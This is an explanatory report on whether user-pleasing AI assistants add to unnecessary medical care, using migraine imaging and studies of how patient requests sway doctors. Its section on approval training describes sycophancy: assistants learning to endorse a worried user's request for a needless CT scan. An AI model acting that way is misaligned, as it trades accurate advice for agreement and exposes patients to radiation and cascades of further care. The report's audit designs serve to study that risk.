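# Do user-pleasing AI assistants increase unnecessary medical care?

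## Unnecessary care, patient requests and assistants trained on approval

Low-value care is a test, treatment or referral whose expected benefit to the patient is too small to justify its harms or cost. Doctors provide some of it because a patient asks for it, or because they think the patient wants it. Many people now also take medical questions to AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which companies train partly on what people approve of. This training might lead an assistant to yield to a patient's wishes, as doctors sometimes do, and so increase unnecessary care. But an assistant might also refuse such requests more consistently than a doctor who is short of time.

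Many people could be affected. More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions each week, by OpenAI's own count in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all respondents use them to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

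### A scan for a typical migraine

Suppose a 35-year-old woman has had the same kind of headache for several years, with no change in its character. It throbs on one side or the other for most of a day, comes with nausea, and is bad enough to stop her working. These features meet the standard diagnostic criteria for migraine. Her doctor examines her nervous system and finds nothing wrong. But she has been reading about brain tumors and asks for a CT scan, which uses X-rays to build a picture of the brain.

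Medical societies advise against the scan. A systematic review for the American Headache Society, *Neuroimaging for Migraine* (2019), drew on 23 studies and concluded that significant abnormalities appear no more common in patients like her than in the general population. It gave its highest grade to the recommendation that such patients do not need a scan. The American College of Radiology rates every form of head CT and MRI as "Usually Not Appropriate" for migraine with a normal examination. *Acute Headache in Adults* records that both societies also listed headache imaging in Choosing Wisely, a campaign begun in the US in 2012 in which medical societies name tests and treatments to question.

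One reason not to order the scan is that it is unlikely to find anything significant. *An Approach to Identifying Headache Patients That Require Neuroimaging* cites a pooled estimate that 0.18% of migraine patients with a normal examination, or about 1 in 550, have a significant abnormality on a scan, though individual studies report rates from 0% to 3.1%. Even the pooled figure overstates the benefit, because a significant abnormality may not be the cause of the headaches, and finding it does not always lead to a treatment that helps.

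This benefit is small, and there are several harms to weigh against it, including radiation. Smith-Bindman, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Projected Lifetime Cancer Risks From Current Computed Tomography Imaging*, projected that the 22.5 million head CTs performed on US adults in 2023 would eventually cause about 7,300 cancers, or roughly one for every 3,000 scans. This figure is an average over adults of all ages. It comes from a risk model that relies heavily on studies of atomic bomb survivors, and nobody has counted the actual cancers. The risk to one patient is small, and she could avoid it by having an MRI instead.

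An MRI, however, is more likely than a CT to turn up incidental findings, meaning abnormalities that nobody was looking for and that are unrelated to the complaint. These are often found on brain scans. In *Incidental Intracranial Findings and Their Clinical Impact*, researchers scanned 1,006 people aged 50 to 66 from the general population and found at least one in 21.8% of them. A woman of 35 having a CT would face a lower chance, since CT shows less detail and many such findings become more common with age. Many incidental findings are harmless, but the researchers judged that 15.1% of the participants had one that was clinically relevant, and a patient cannot know in advance which kind she will get.

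A test result often sets off a cascade of further tests, visits and treatments. For example, a radiologist reports a small cyst or a few pale spots in the white matter. The doctor, who cannot ignore a written report, orders a more detailed scan or refers the patient to a neurologist, who may want another scan in a year to check that nothing has grown. *Diagnosis and management of migraine in ten steps* warns that such insignificant findings alarm patients and lead to more unnecessary testing, and *Neuroimaging of headaches in patients with normal neurological examination* adds that some patients go on to futile or harmful procedures. According to *Incidental findings on brain imaging and blood tests*, doctors often scan people with chronic headache at the patient's own request, to reassure them, but rarely ask them to consent to the chance of an incidental finding.

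Doctors in the US order brain imaging at 12% of outpatient headache visits, at a cost of about $1 billion a year, according to the American Headache Society's *Updated Guidelines for Neuroimaging in Migraine*. That total includes scans that patients needed.

Despite all this, both the patient and the doctor have reasons to want the scan. The patient is frightened now and hopes a clear scan will end the fear, while the radiation and the cascade are remote possibilities that she may never have heard of. Randolph Evans, lead author of the American Headache Society's guideline, says that doctors often scan people with migraine because of the "expectations, concerns, and anxiety of patients and family". Physician's Weekly, a trade publication, says doctors are also influenced by legal risk, busy clinics in which ordering a test is a shortcut, and the wish to appease a patient who has asked. A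 doctor who misses a tumor can be sued, but if a needless scan leads to a needless operation two years later, probably nobody will trace the operation back to the scan.

### Overuse, underuse and who decides what has value

Scanning the woman with typical migraine is overuse, meaning care that should be withheld. If she had a fever, a history of cancer, or headaches that began after the age of 50 or followed a head injury, the ACR would rate a scan "Usually Appropriate", and refusing one would probably be underuse, meaning a failure to give care that she should get. Doctors call such features red flags. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) says in its notes on the Choosing Wisely recommendation that not all severe headaches are migraine, and that a doctor needs to take a careful history and examine the patient before diagnosing it. Any test of an assistant therefore has to check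 for both errors, because a chatbot that talked everybody out of a scan would cause no overuse but would eventually leave somebody's tumor undetected.

The line between the two is not always clear. The ACR treats headaches that are becoming more frequent as a red flag and rates imaging for them as usually appropriate. The American Headache Society says only that doctors may consider a scan, and it acknowledges that most of its advice on unusual features rests on consensus, with little or no research behind it. The Society also lists a "first or worst" migraine among the reasons to consider a scan. So a patient who pleads for a scan by saying "this is the worst one I have ever had" is also giving medically relevant information, and a doctor or an assistant that then recommends imaging may be responding to that information rather than to the pressure.

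Medical writers also disagree about whose values count. In *Understanding healthcare efficiency*, Bock, Vaassen and colleagues (2025) reviewed how these terms are used and found "low-value care" somewhat ambiguous, because some writers judge value by cost-effectiveness and others by what the patient prefers. The review also cites expert estimates that 10–30% of health services are wasteful, a range wide enough to suggest that much depends on the definition. If relief from fear counts as a benefit, the scan looks less wasteful. The American Headache Society accepts that scans can lower costs for some patients who have psychiatric conditions alongside migraine, but even for them it recommends a strong relationship with the doctor and an explanation of how little scans find. Most research on assistants avoids the disagreement by using a guideline as the standard, which is reasonable for clear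 cases such as typical migraine but less so when the guideline itself is based on opinion.

### How approval enters the training of an assistant

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Such a model can write fluent medical prose but does not reliably answer the question it is given. Developers therefore train it further on judgments of its answers. In the main form of this approval training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The assistant then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant to make the kinds of answers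 that score highly more likely.

The weakness is that people can prefer an answer for reasons other than its accuracy. Most people can judge whether a reply is clear and kind more easily than whether it is medically right, and most like to hear that they have a point. If raters even slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the reward model can pick up that preference, and training can build it into the assistant. The result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with what the user believes or wants at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In the migraine case, a sycophantic reply would tell the woman that a CT scan is a sensible step given how worried she is. This outcome is not inevitable. A rater with medical training might mark that reply down, and developers do consult doctors. OpenAI, for example, works with hundreds of physicians to write the health scenarios and marking schemes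 it uses to test its models.

### Two routes to more care

An assistant could add to unnecessary care by recommending or ordering it. If the woman with migraine asks a chatbot whether she should have a scan, or her doctor asks a clinical version of the product, the assistant might say yes. For now, a human still has to order the scan, but assistants may be getting closer to doing so themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*, agents that can operate a computer and carry out work across healthcare software. An assistant would need that kind of access to place an order itself.

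Assistants could also increase unnecessary care by prompting patients to ask for it, even without recommending anything. If an assistant lists a brain tumor among the possible causes of headache, or explains what a CT scan can show, a patient might go to her doctor with a request she would not otherwise have made. *What Patients Are Really Looking for When They Turn to AI* (Sim, 2026) reports a similar case from Ashwin Ramaswamy, a urologist in New York. A patient awaiting surgery for bladder stones and an obstructed prostate had used AI to research a different procedure and wanted to discuss it. It was one that Ramaswamy "would never have recommended to him" and that would have left some of his problems untreated. A clinician must still agree to the procedure, so the effect on care depends on how often clinicians give in to such requests.

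Surveys suggest that the second route is common and that it can either increase or reduce care. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, draws on a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health information in the previous 30 days, 59% used it for research before seeing a doctor. 46% of users said it made them more confident in talking to a clinician or asking questions. But 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures, and 14% of recent users had skipped a visit because of what it told them. These are self-reports, and patients are not well placed to judge whether a test was unnecessary or a skipped visit was safe. Still, they are reason enough not to assume that an assistant can only increase care.

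### Three questions, and a comparison

The worry about user-pleasing assistants bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

1. Does the assistant recommend too much when nobody presses it? A researcher can test this by giving it a written case, such as the woman's history and examination, without any mention of a scan, and comparing its advice with the guideline.
2. Does a request raise the rate? For this the researcher presents the same case twice, once with a sentence such as "I would like a CT scan" and once without. The difference in how often the assistant recommends the scan is the request effect. It is meaningful only if the medical facts stay the same in both versions.
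3. Is approval training the cause? The cleanest test compares two versions of one model that differ only in that training.

An assistant could recommend scans to half of all migraine patients, whether or not they asked for one. This would look more like excessive caution than an attempt to please, and training the model to resist pressure would not fix it. Another assistant might almost never suggest a scan unprompted but agree as soon as the patient asks. Even that would not show that approval training was the cause. The model might have learned to agree earlier, from text in which doctors grant patients' requests, or from training to follow instructions, which is useful in nearly every other setting. This third question, whether approval training is the cause, is the hardest for outsiders to answer because companies seldom release the matched versions of a model needed to test it.

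A yes to all three would still not show that assistants amplify unnecessary care, because that depends on how much care people would otherwise have had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant recommends a scan to 5 of every 100 people with typical migraine who only describe their symptoms, and to 20 of every 100 who ask for one. If doctors would have ordered 30 scans in response to the same 100 requests, people who followed the assistant's advice would have fewer scans than otherwise, despite its sycophancy, but they would have more if doctors would have ordered only 10.

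The right comparison also depends on what the person would have done without the chatbot. If they would have gone to the doctor anyway, the comparison is with that doctor's habits. If they would have searched the web, or taken a painkiller and waited, a chatbot's suggestion to get checked may lead to care that would never otherwise have happened. A poll by KFF, a health policy research organization, found that 58% of adults who had used AI for advice on physical health in the past year later followed up with a doctor or other provider. The poll does not show how many of them would have gone without the AI advice.

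## How unnecessary care is measured

Whether assistants add to unnecessary care depends partly on how much patients already get. That amount is hard to count because bills and medical records don't mark scans as unnecessary. Researchers have to infer which care was unnecessary, and their methods give very different totals. The method also determines what counts as a mistake in a test of a chatbot.

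### Insurance claims

Most national figures come from insurance claims, the bills that doctors and hospitals send to insurers. A claim lists the service, the date and a diagnosis code, and the insurer also has the patient's age, sex and earlier claims. Claims don't include the conversation, the examination or the reason for the order. To find low-value care, a researcher has to write a rule, such as "a head scan billed with a diagnosis of headache and no code for anything that would justify the scan".

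*Measuring Health Care Quality and Value* (Schwartz, 2015) describes 26 such rules, which Schwartz and four colleagues first published in 2014. They took the services from Choosing Wisely, similar lists and the medical literature, then applied the rules to the 2009 claims of 1,360,908 people aged 65 or over in traditional Medicare, the US public insurance program mainly for older people.

Each rule has a broad and a narrow version. The broad version catches more low-value care (it is more sensitive), but it also wrongly counts more care that patients needed (it is less specific). For headache, the broad rule counts head scans billed with a headache diagnosis, except for sudden "thunderclap" headaches and headaches after an injury. The narrow rule also excludes patients whose claim lists epilepsy, stroke, cancer or one of several other reasons to scan.

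| Service (figures from Schwartz) | Uses per 100 patients, broad | Uses per 100 patients, narrow | Yearly cost, broad | Yearly cost, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head imaging for headache | 3.4 | 2.4 | $211 million | $146 million |
| Imaging for low back pain | 12.4 | 4.5 | $226 million | $82 million |
| Colon cancer screening in older patients | 7.7 | 0.9 | $573 million | $7 million |
| Stents or angioplasty for stable heart disease | 0.8 | 0.1 | $2.8 billion | $212 million |
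| Vertebroplasty (cement injected into a fractured vertebra) | 0.3 | 0.3 | $199 million | $196 million |
| All 26 services | 80 | 33 | $8.5 billion | $1.9 billion |

Under the broad rules, 42% of patients received at least one low-value service in the year, and these services made up 2.7% of Medicare spending on the patients' hospital and medical care. Under the narrow rules, the figures were 25% and 0.6%. About two-thirds of the drop in spending comes from stents and stress tests for stable heart disease, because the narrow rules count these only in patients who have already had a heart attack. For colon cancer screening, the main change is the age above which it counts as low-value, which rises from 75 to 85. The figures for vertebroplasty hardly change, because its value depends little on details missing from insurance claims.

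Researchers can check such rules against full medical records. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* cites a 2019 study that did this for rules based on Choosing Wisely and found a median sensitivity of 80% and a median specificity of 88%. Even with these fairly good rates, false alarms can outnumber correct flags when low-value care is uncommon. If 100 of every 1,000 services were low-value, a rule with those rates would correctly flag 80 of them and wrongly flag 108 appropriate services.

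Many kinds of overuse cannot be identified from insurance claims. *Developing indicators for measuring low-value care* examined 824 Choosing Wisely recommendations from four countries and found only 17 measurable in hospital data. Schwartz left out scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs because a claim does not show how likely a clot was. Doctors can also change the reason they record for a service. Kim and Fendrick (2025), in *Projected Savings From Reducing Low-Value Services in Medicare*, warn that if Medicare stopped paying for head scans after fainting, some doctors might bill them as scans for a fall.

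Rates of unnecessary care also depend on the denominator. Schwartz's rate of 3.4 head scans is per 100 people in Medicare, most of whom never saw a doctor about a headache. It cannot be compared directly with the American Headache Society's finding that doctors order brain imaging at 12% of headache visits. *Rates of Low-Value Service in Australian Public Hospitals* uses as its denominator only patients who could have received the service but had no good reason to. This is closer to what an audit of an assistant measures.

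### Regions, panels and charts

An older approach compares regions. If doctors in one region spend far more than doctors in another on equally sick patients, and the patients do no better, the extra spending may be unnecessary. This method doesn't require anyone to judge individual services, but it also doesn't identify which ones are wasteful, and it misses waste that is common everywhere. Schwartz found that low-value spending ranged from $227 per patient in regions at the 5th percentile to $416 in regions at the 95th. An analyst who used the lower-spending regions as the benchmark would report $189 of waste per patient in the higher-spending ones and overlook the $227 spent in both.

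Regions that used more of one kind of low-value care also tended to use more of others, with an average correlation of 0.33 among five of the six categories. The sixth, operations outside cardiology, did not follow the pattern. This suggests some common causes but does not identify them. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, concluded that local practice habits matter more than the type of insurer. PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for single-payer insurance, quotes this conclusion.

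Expert panels judge the service itself. In the best-known approach, the RAND/UCLA method, panelists read a summary of the evidence, rate how appropriate a service is for each of many kinds of patient, then discuss their disagreements and rate again. Panelists were originally asked to ignore cost, so a panel can call a service appropriate even if it is very expensive for what it achieves. In *Selecting indicators for the measurement of low-value care using German claims data*, 62 experts assessed 42 possible indicators, considered whether German insurance data could support each one, and accepted 24. Such results depend on who sits on the panel, and surgeons may well judge an operation more favorably than family doctors do.

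In a chart review, a clinician reads the patient's record and decides whether the service was justified. The record includes symptoms and examination findings, so researchers use it to check claims. But chart review is expensive, and Schwartz considers it unfeasible on a large scale. The doctor who ordered the test also wrote the record, and a doctor who gave in to a frightened patient might write "worsening headache, rule out mass" and leave out the argument that came before.

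### Actors, written cases and priced plans

None of these methods can easily separate the effect of a patient's request from the effect of the illness, because people who ask for scans may have worse headaches. To separate the two, a researcher has to keep the illness the same whether or not the patient asks for a scan.

One way to measure unnecessary care is to send a standardized patient, a trained actor who presents the same scripted case, to many clinicians and count what they order. Since the script stays the same, differences in care come from the clinicians or from a line the researcher deliberately changed. The clinicians are at work and usually believe the patient is real. But an actor can fake a history more easily than a swollen joint, each visit costs money, and some clinicians guess that the patient is an actor. The actor is also normally a stranger, whereas many real requests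 come from people the doctor has known for years.

A vignette, or written case description, is much cheaper. A researcher can give it to thousands of doctors, or to a model thousands of times with one sentence changed. But doctors are reporting what they would do, without the pressure of a full waiting room or a worried patient, and they may give the textbook answer. This matters less for a chatbot, since replying to text is its ordinary use. However, a vignette normally includes every relevant fact, while a real user might forget to mention that the headaches began after a fall. Most audits of assistants nevertheless use vignettes.

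Researchers can also add up the standard prices of everything a doctor or assistant recommends for a case. Schwartz used the national median payment for each service, so that local price differences would not look like differences in care. The total includes small extras that lists of unnecessary care leave out, such as a second blood test or an early follow-up visit. But price is a poor guide to value, because a plan can be cheap at first when it misses a brain tumor, and an expensive scan may be the right choice.

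### How common and how costly it is

MedPAC adopted Schwartz's rules, added five from the same researchers and has since updated the results. In 2013, 23% to 38% of people in traditional Medicare received at least one of the 31 services, at a cost of $2.6 billion to $7.1 billion, depending on whether MedPAC used the narrow or broad version of the rules. RealClearInvestigations' *Waste of the Day* (2025) reports MedPAC's finding that 37% of patients received one in 2023, close to the upper figure from ten years earlier. The services cost $2 billion that year under the narrow version and $5.9 billion under the broad one.

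Estimates depend on how many services a study includes as well as how strictly it defines unnecessary care. Kim and Fendrick used strict definitions but included 47 services, and scaled their results up to everybody in Medicare. They estimated that unnecessary use of these services cost Medicare $3.6 billion a year from 2018 to 2020, and patients another $800 million a year. Screening for chronic lung disease and for bacteria in the urine cost the most, and neither is among Schwartz's 26 services.

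People with private insurance get low-value care too. CommonWealth Beacon reports that one in four commercially insured people in Massachusetts received at least one low-value service in 2024. *A quality improvement program in Virginia reduced low-value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) cites expert estimates of $100 billion to $225 billion a year for the whole US, or roughly 2% to 6% of the $4.1 trillion that Americans spent on personal health care in 2023. The $5.9 billion on MedPAC's list is about 0.6% of Medicare's spending that year. Much of this difference arises because the claims figures cover a few dozen services that a computer can recognize, while the larger estimates try to cover all low-value care.

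### Choosing Wisely as an answer key

Many researchers use Choosing Wisely as the standard for marking an assistant's advice right or wrong. According to the ABIM Foundation's *Choosing Wisely* page, the campaign began in 2012 with nine medical societies and 45 examples of tests and treatments that doctors commonly used without strong evidence. By 2023, more than 80 societies had joined and the list had passed 700 recommendations. The US campaign has since ended, and the foundation no longer maintains the lists. The family doctors' society has stopped updating its list, according to AAFP's *American Family Physician and Choosing Wisely*, while the pathologists' society, ASCP (2024), moved its recommendations into its own program. Sister campaigns continue abroad, including one in Norway.

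The Choosing Wisely campaign got doctors talking about overuse, but it is less clear that the campaign reduced overuse. The Lown Institute's *What have we learned after ten years of “Choosing Wisely”?* says that studies found little change in the use of the listed services.

A list that nobody updates becomes a worse standard as the evidence changes. The items are also very unequal. The physician Ishani Ganguli and colleagues classified 626 of the recommendations by cost, potential for direct harm and likelihood of setting off a cascade of further care. They found that the share of low-cost services grew over the years, and Ganguli argued for concentrating on the services that do the most damage (Healio, 2022). The researchers acknowledged that their ratings were subjective and that nobody had validated them.

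If an audit scores an unnecessary EEG for headache and an unnecessary carotid endarterectomy in a patient without symptoms as one error each, an assistant that wrongly recommends the operation does no worse than one that wrongly recommends the EEG. An EEG records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp. Carotid endarterectomy is an operation to clear an artery in the neck, and it can itself cause a stroke. On the broad definitions in Schwartz's data, doctors provided each of these listed services to about one patient in a thousand, but the EEGs cost $3 million and the operations $263 million.

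Some items are also in dispute. Almost 7% of Medicare patients had a spinal injection for low back pain in 2023, costing $1.3 billion, more than a fifth of MedPAC's broad total. RealClearInvestigations notes that medical experts disagree about whether the injections work. An assistant that suggests one may be following a different guideline, in which case marking it wrong would show only that it disagrees with the list. Finnish editors ran into the same problem when they drafted 106 recommendations from existing guidelines. *Highlighting the need for de-implementation* reports that they published 62 and rejected eight of the others because the evidence was too weak for a strong recommendation. A good answer key should therefore include only current items that the main medical societies agree on. Each test case must also rule out the exceptions. For example, a headache vignette can specify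 a normal examination and no red flags.

### What one needless test can set off

Nearly all these counts include only the first service. *Prevalence and Cost of Care Cascades After Low-Value Preoperative Electrocardiogram* (Ganguli, Lupo and colleagues, 2019) examined the care that followed. An electrocardiogram (EKG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It is quick and painless, and costs Medicare about $50. Routine EKGs before cataract surgery, a low-risk eye operation, do not improve results.

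The researchers studied 110,183 Medicare patients who had cataract surgery and no known heart disease. Of these, 12,408 had an EKG beforehand. Within 90 days, 15.9% of this group had at least one event that the EKG could have led to, usually another heart test or a visit to a cardiologist. Older people have heart tests anyway, so the researchers subtracted the rate among patients who had the operation without an EKG. This left between 5 and 11 extra events per 100 patients. The lower figure leaves out heart tests done before the operation, some of which may have been routine preparation.

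The extra care cost up to $565 per patient, or about $35 million a year across Medicare. The EKGs themselves cost $3.3 million. About one extra patient received treatment for every 300 EKGs, and the claims do not show whether the treatment helped.

The $35 million may be too high. Patients who had an EKG were somewhat older and sicker. After the researchers adjusted for this, these patients' total Medicare bills were still $1,707 higher, three times the difference in heart care spending, so the two groups may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. But even a fraction of the $35 million would exceed the cost of the EKGs themselves. Kim and Fendrick cite a similar result for prostate cancer screening, where each dollar spent on low-value tests led to another $6 of related care. An audit that counts only the price of the test an assistant recommends will probably understate the cost of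 a bad recommendation.

Pressure for these EKGs comes from eye clinics as well as patients. Primary care doctors interviewed for *Routine preoperative assessment for cataract surgery is a source of frustration* complained that the clinics wanted the tests.

### Overuse from lack of knowledge

Doctors may also order a low-value test because they do not know it is low-value. Jonathan Vandergrift and colleagues examined this in July 2026, using an exam run by the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), which certifies US specialists in internal medicine. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) summarizes the study, which covered 7,089 general internists and 898,365 of their Medicare patients. After statistical adjustment, 31.0% of patients whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter received at least one of 25 low-value services in a year, compared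 with 28.6% of patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter.

ABIM's *Study associates higher LKA scores with lower use of low-value services* (2026) attributes much of the gap to two tests. One measures a thyroid hormone in people with an underactive thyroid, and the other screens men aged 75 and over for prostate cancer. The gap for imaging was small (13.8% versus 13.2%).

This suggests that lack of knowledge, rather than pressure, causes some overuse but probably not most of it, since well over a quarter of the best-scoring doctors' patients still received a low-value service. The study is cross-sectional, so it cannot show that learning more would change what a doctor orders. Doctors who know more might also be better at explaining a refusal, so knowledge and resistance to pressure would be hard to tell apart. ABIM, which employs the lead and senior authors, has an interest in showing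 that its exam matters.

Some doctors order tests that they know guidelines advise against. Healthcare Innovation's *Choosing Wisely* quotes a primary care doctor, Rourke, who knows the advice against early scans for back pain but orders them when "unable to convince suffering patients to wait". An assistant could recommend an unnecessary test because it lacks the guideline or because it gives way to the user despite having it. Better information would address only the first problem.

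### Why an audit has to count both errors

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people with headaches consult an assistant, and 10 of them need a scan. The assistant recommends a scan to all 10 and to 5% of the other 990, or about 50 people. Its advice is right for 95% of the patients, but about 50 of the roughly 60 scans it recommends (83%) are unnecessary. This share is high because the people who do not need a scan outnumber those who do by 99 to 1.

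Two other imaginary assistants recommend fewer scans. One recommends them to 8 of the 10 and to 1% of the rest. The other never recommends a scan.

| Assistant (invented) | Correct advice | Unnecessary scans | Needed scans missed | Share of recommended scans that are unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 95% | about 50 | 0 | 83% |
| Reluctant | 98.8% | about 10 | 2 | 55% |
| Never scans | 99% | 0 | 10 | none recommended |

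The assistant that never recommends a scan has the best accuracy and no overuse, but it misses every patient who needed a scan. It would rank first in an audit that contained only typical migraines. Choosing between the other two is harder because the reluctant assistant spares about 40 people an unnecessary scan but misses two who needed one. The better choice depends on what the scans would have found and how much harm the delay would do.

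The share of recommended scans that are unnecessary also depends on how many of the patients need one. If a researcher tested the cautious assistant on 50 patients who need a scan and 50 who do not, only about 5% of its recommended scans would be unnecessary, even though it behaves exactly as before. The result therefore applies only to a population with the same mix of patients.

Schwartz warns that whatever leads doctors to give low-value care may also lead them to give valuable care, so a program that cuts one may cut the other. He recommends measuring overuse and underuse together. For an assistant, this means reporting how often it recommends a service to people who do not need it and how often it fails to recommend it to people who do. To estimate the number of unnecessary scans in practice, a researcher must then apply those two rates to the patients who actually use the assistant.

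## Experiments and records on how patient requests change what doctors do

Patients who ask for a test or a drug may be sicker than those who don't, or may have picked a doctor who tends to agree. The clearest evidence on how requests affect care therefore comes from experiments in which researchers decide who asks.

### Actors who asked for an antidepressant

Kravitz, Epstein and colleagues (2005) ran the best-known of these experiments, reported in *Influence of patients' requests for direct-to-consumer advertised antidepressants*. They sent actors on 298 unannounced visits to 152 family doctors and general internists in California and New York. Some actors described major depression, for which antidepressants are a standard treatment. Others described adjustment disorder, an excessive reaction to a stressful event such as a divorce. Kravitz said that prescribing antidepressants for the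 second group's mild, recent symptoms was "at the margin of clinical appropriateness". Each doctor saw one actor with each condition.

The researchers also decided at random what the actor would ask for. NIMH's *Actor-Patients' Requests for Medications Boost Prescribing for Depression* (2005), a press release from the US government institute that funded the work, describes the scripts. In a third of visits, the actor mentioned a commercial and asked for Paxil, a brand of antidepressant. In another third, the actor mentioned a television program about depression and asked about medication in general. In the rest, the actor made no request.

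| What the actor asked for | Doctor prescribed an antidepressant for major depression | Doctor prescribed an antidepressant for adjustment disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 10% |
| Medication in general | 76% | 39% |
| Paxil by name | 53% | 55% |

Both kinds of request raised prescribing for both conditions. The largest increase was 45 percentage points, for actors portraying adjustment disorder who asked for Paxil. Doctors prescribed three times as often for major depression as for adjustment disorder when there was no request, and about twice as often after a general request. After a request for Paxil, they prescribed about equally often for both. Each percentage is based on only about 50 visits, so the experiment can't rule out a moderate difference between the two conditions after a Paxil request.

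Between 53% and 61% of the doctors invited at each site agreed to take part. They did not know when an actor would come, and they suspected that a patient was an actor in 13% of visits. Doctors who know they are in a study may be more careful than usual, so requests might have even more effect in ordinary visits.

### When a request improves care

In the same experiment, actors who described major depression but made no request often got too little care. Initial care counted as minimally acceptable if the doctor prescribed an antidepressant, referred the patient to a mental health service or arranged a follow-up visit within two weeks. Among actors who described major depression, 56% of those who made no request got such care, compared with 90% of those who asked for Paxil and 98% of those who made a general request. So requests reduced underuse of care for major depression but increased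 overuse for adjustment disorder.

Part of this improvement follows from the definition of acceptable care, which an antidepressant prescription alone is enough to meet. But requests also affected diagnosis. Doctors recorded a diagnosis of depression for 88% of the actors portraying major depression who made a request, compared with 65% of those who did not, according to NIMH. *Patients' requests for antidepressants can influence physician evaluation of depression* (deGier, 2006) describes a follow-up analysis in which doctors evaluated patients who made a general request more thoroughly for depression than the others, and were more likely to check whether these patients were suicidal.

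Doctors probably respond to requests because requests give them information. The actors also complained of back or wrist pain, which could easily have taken up the whole visit. A patient who mentions depression directs the doctor's attention to it and shows willingness to accept treatment. The experiment assigned requests at random, so asking revealed nothing about how ill the actor's character was. But the doctors couldn't know this, and in an ordinary clinic people who ask for an antidepressant probably are more likely to need one. It is therefore reasonable for a doctor to give a request some weight, but a mistake to let it outweigh the diagnosis, as may have happened when actors portraying adjustment disorder asked for Paxil.

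Doctors apparently sometimes prescribe a drug because the patient wants it, even when that wish has not changed their view of the illness. CIDRAP's *Study finds patient pressure can sway antibiotic prescribing* reports an experiment in which doctors read about a patient with a possible infection who had either high or low expectations of getting antibiotics. Doctors were more willing to prescribe when expectations were high, yet both groups put the chance that the infection was bacterial, and so might respond to antibiotics, at around 40%.

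### Painkillers on video

McKinlay, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2014) used films instead of visits, so that each doctor in a group saw the same performance. They showed 192 primary care doctors from six US states two cases. One patient had symptoms that strongly suggested sciatica, a nerve pain that runs down the leg, and the other had osteoarthritis of the knee. In half of the sciatica films, the patient brought up oxycodone, a strong opioid, and in the other half the patient asked for something to help with the pain. The knee films varied in the same way, but the drug was Celebrex, a brand of anti-inflammatory painkiller.

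When the patient asked for oxycodone, 19.8% of doctors said they would prescribe it, compared with 1% when the patient asked only for pain relief in general. For Celebrex, the figures were 53% and 24%. The oxycodone request was fairly indirect. *Physician assessments of drug seeking behavior* (Fischer, McKinlay and colleagues, 2017) gives the script, in which the patient has tried a spouse's leftover pills and says "it really worked. I was amazed."

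Fischer and colleagues report that 66% of doctors who heard the oxycodone request would have prescribed some opioid, compared with 55% of those who did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The request mainly moved patients from a weaker opioid to a stronger one, so a researcher who recorded only whether the patient got an opioid would have missed most of the effect.

The request for oxycodone also made more doctors suspect drug-seeking. Of those who heard it, 21% listed drug-seeking as a possible diagnosis, compared with 3% of those who did not. But suspicion made little difference to whether they would have prescribed oxycodone. Two of the 23 suspicious doctors (9%) would have done so, compared with 18 of the other 169 (11%). Some described a compromise, such as a three-day supply while they waited for a scan. So doctors could read the same request as a sign of severe pain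 or addiction, and most were unsure which it was.

The films also varied the patient's race, sex and social class. None of these affected whether doctors granted the request, and neither did the doctor's sex or experience. As with written vignettes, though, the doctors only reported what they would do.

### A request for something the guideline advises against

Oxycodone and Celebrex are reasonable choices for some patients, so these experiments don't always measure requests for low-value care. *Relative importance and interactions of factors influencing low-value care provision* (Roczniewska, Augustsson and colleagues, 2025), a Swedish survey of 593 primary care doctors, tested such requests directly. Each doctor read six short vignettes in which a recent guideline advised against a certain practice and recommended doing nothing. The researchers varied six details, including whether the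 patient strongly requested the practice or was neutral about it. The doctors rated how likely they were to provide it, from 0% to 100%.

The average answer was about 27%. A patient's request raised it by 14 points, the largest of the six effects, and a doctor's good opinion of the practice raised it by 13. The effect of a request depended heavily on the circumstances.

| Circumstance in the vignette | Request effect |
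|---|---|
| The practice takes the doctor little time | 29 points |
| The practice takes the doctor a lot of time | about 0 |
| The practice costs the clinic little | 18 points |
| The practice costs the clinic a lot | 13 points |
| The evidence against the practice is unconvincing | 19 points |
| The evidence against the practice is convincing | 12 points |

One explanation for the result on time is that doctors often agree to requests because it is the quickest way to end the discussion. Agreeing no longer saves time when the practice is slow. If this is right, a hurried doctor will readily order a scan, which takes a few seconds to request, but will resist a procedure they have to perform themselves. Even doctors who had been given good reason to think the practice was useless moved 12 points toward providing it when the patient asked.

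The exact effect sizes are uncertain because the researchers recruited partly through Facebook groups and paid advertising, so the doctors may not be typical. The vignettes also left the practice unnamed, so doctors could not draw on their own knowledge and had to assume that the evidence was convincing or that they had a good opinion of the practice. A doctor who has ordered back scans for 20 years may hold a good opinion of them more firmly than a doctor who is told to assume one.

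### Separating patient demand from the doctor's own motives

Doctors who prescribe a drug because a patient asks for it may be agreeing reluctantly, or they may be glad of the request because they earn money from the drug and the request makes it easier to sell. Researchers in China and Mali designed experiments to tell these cases apart.

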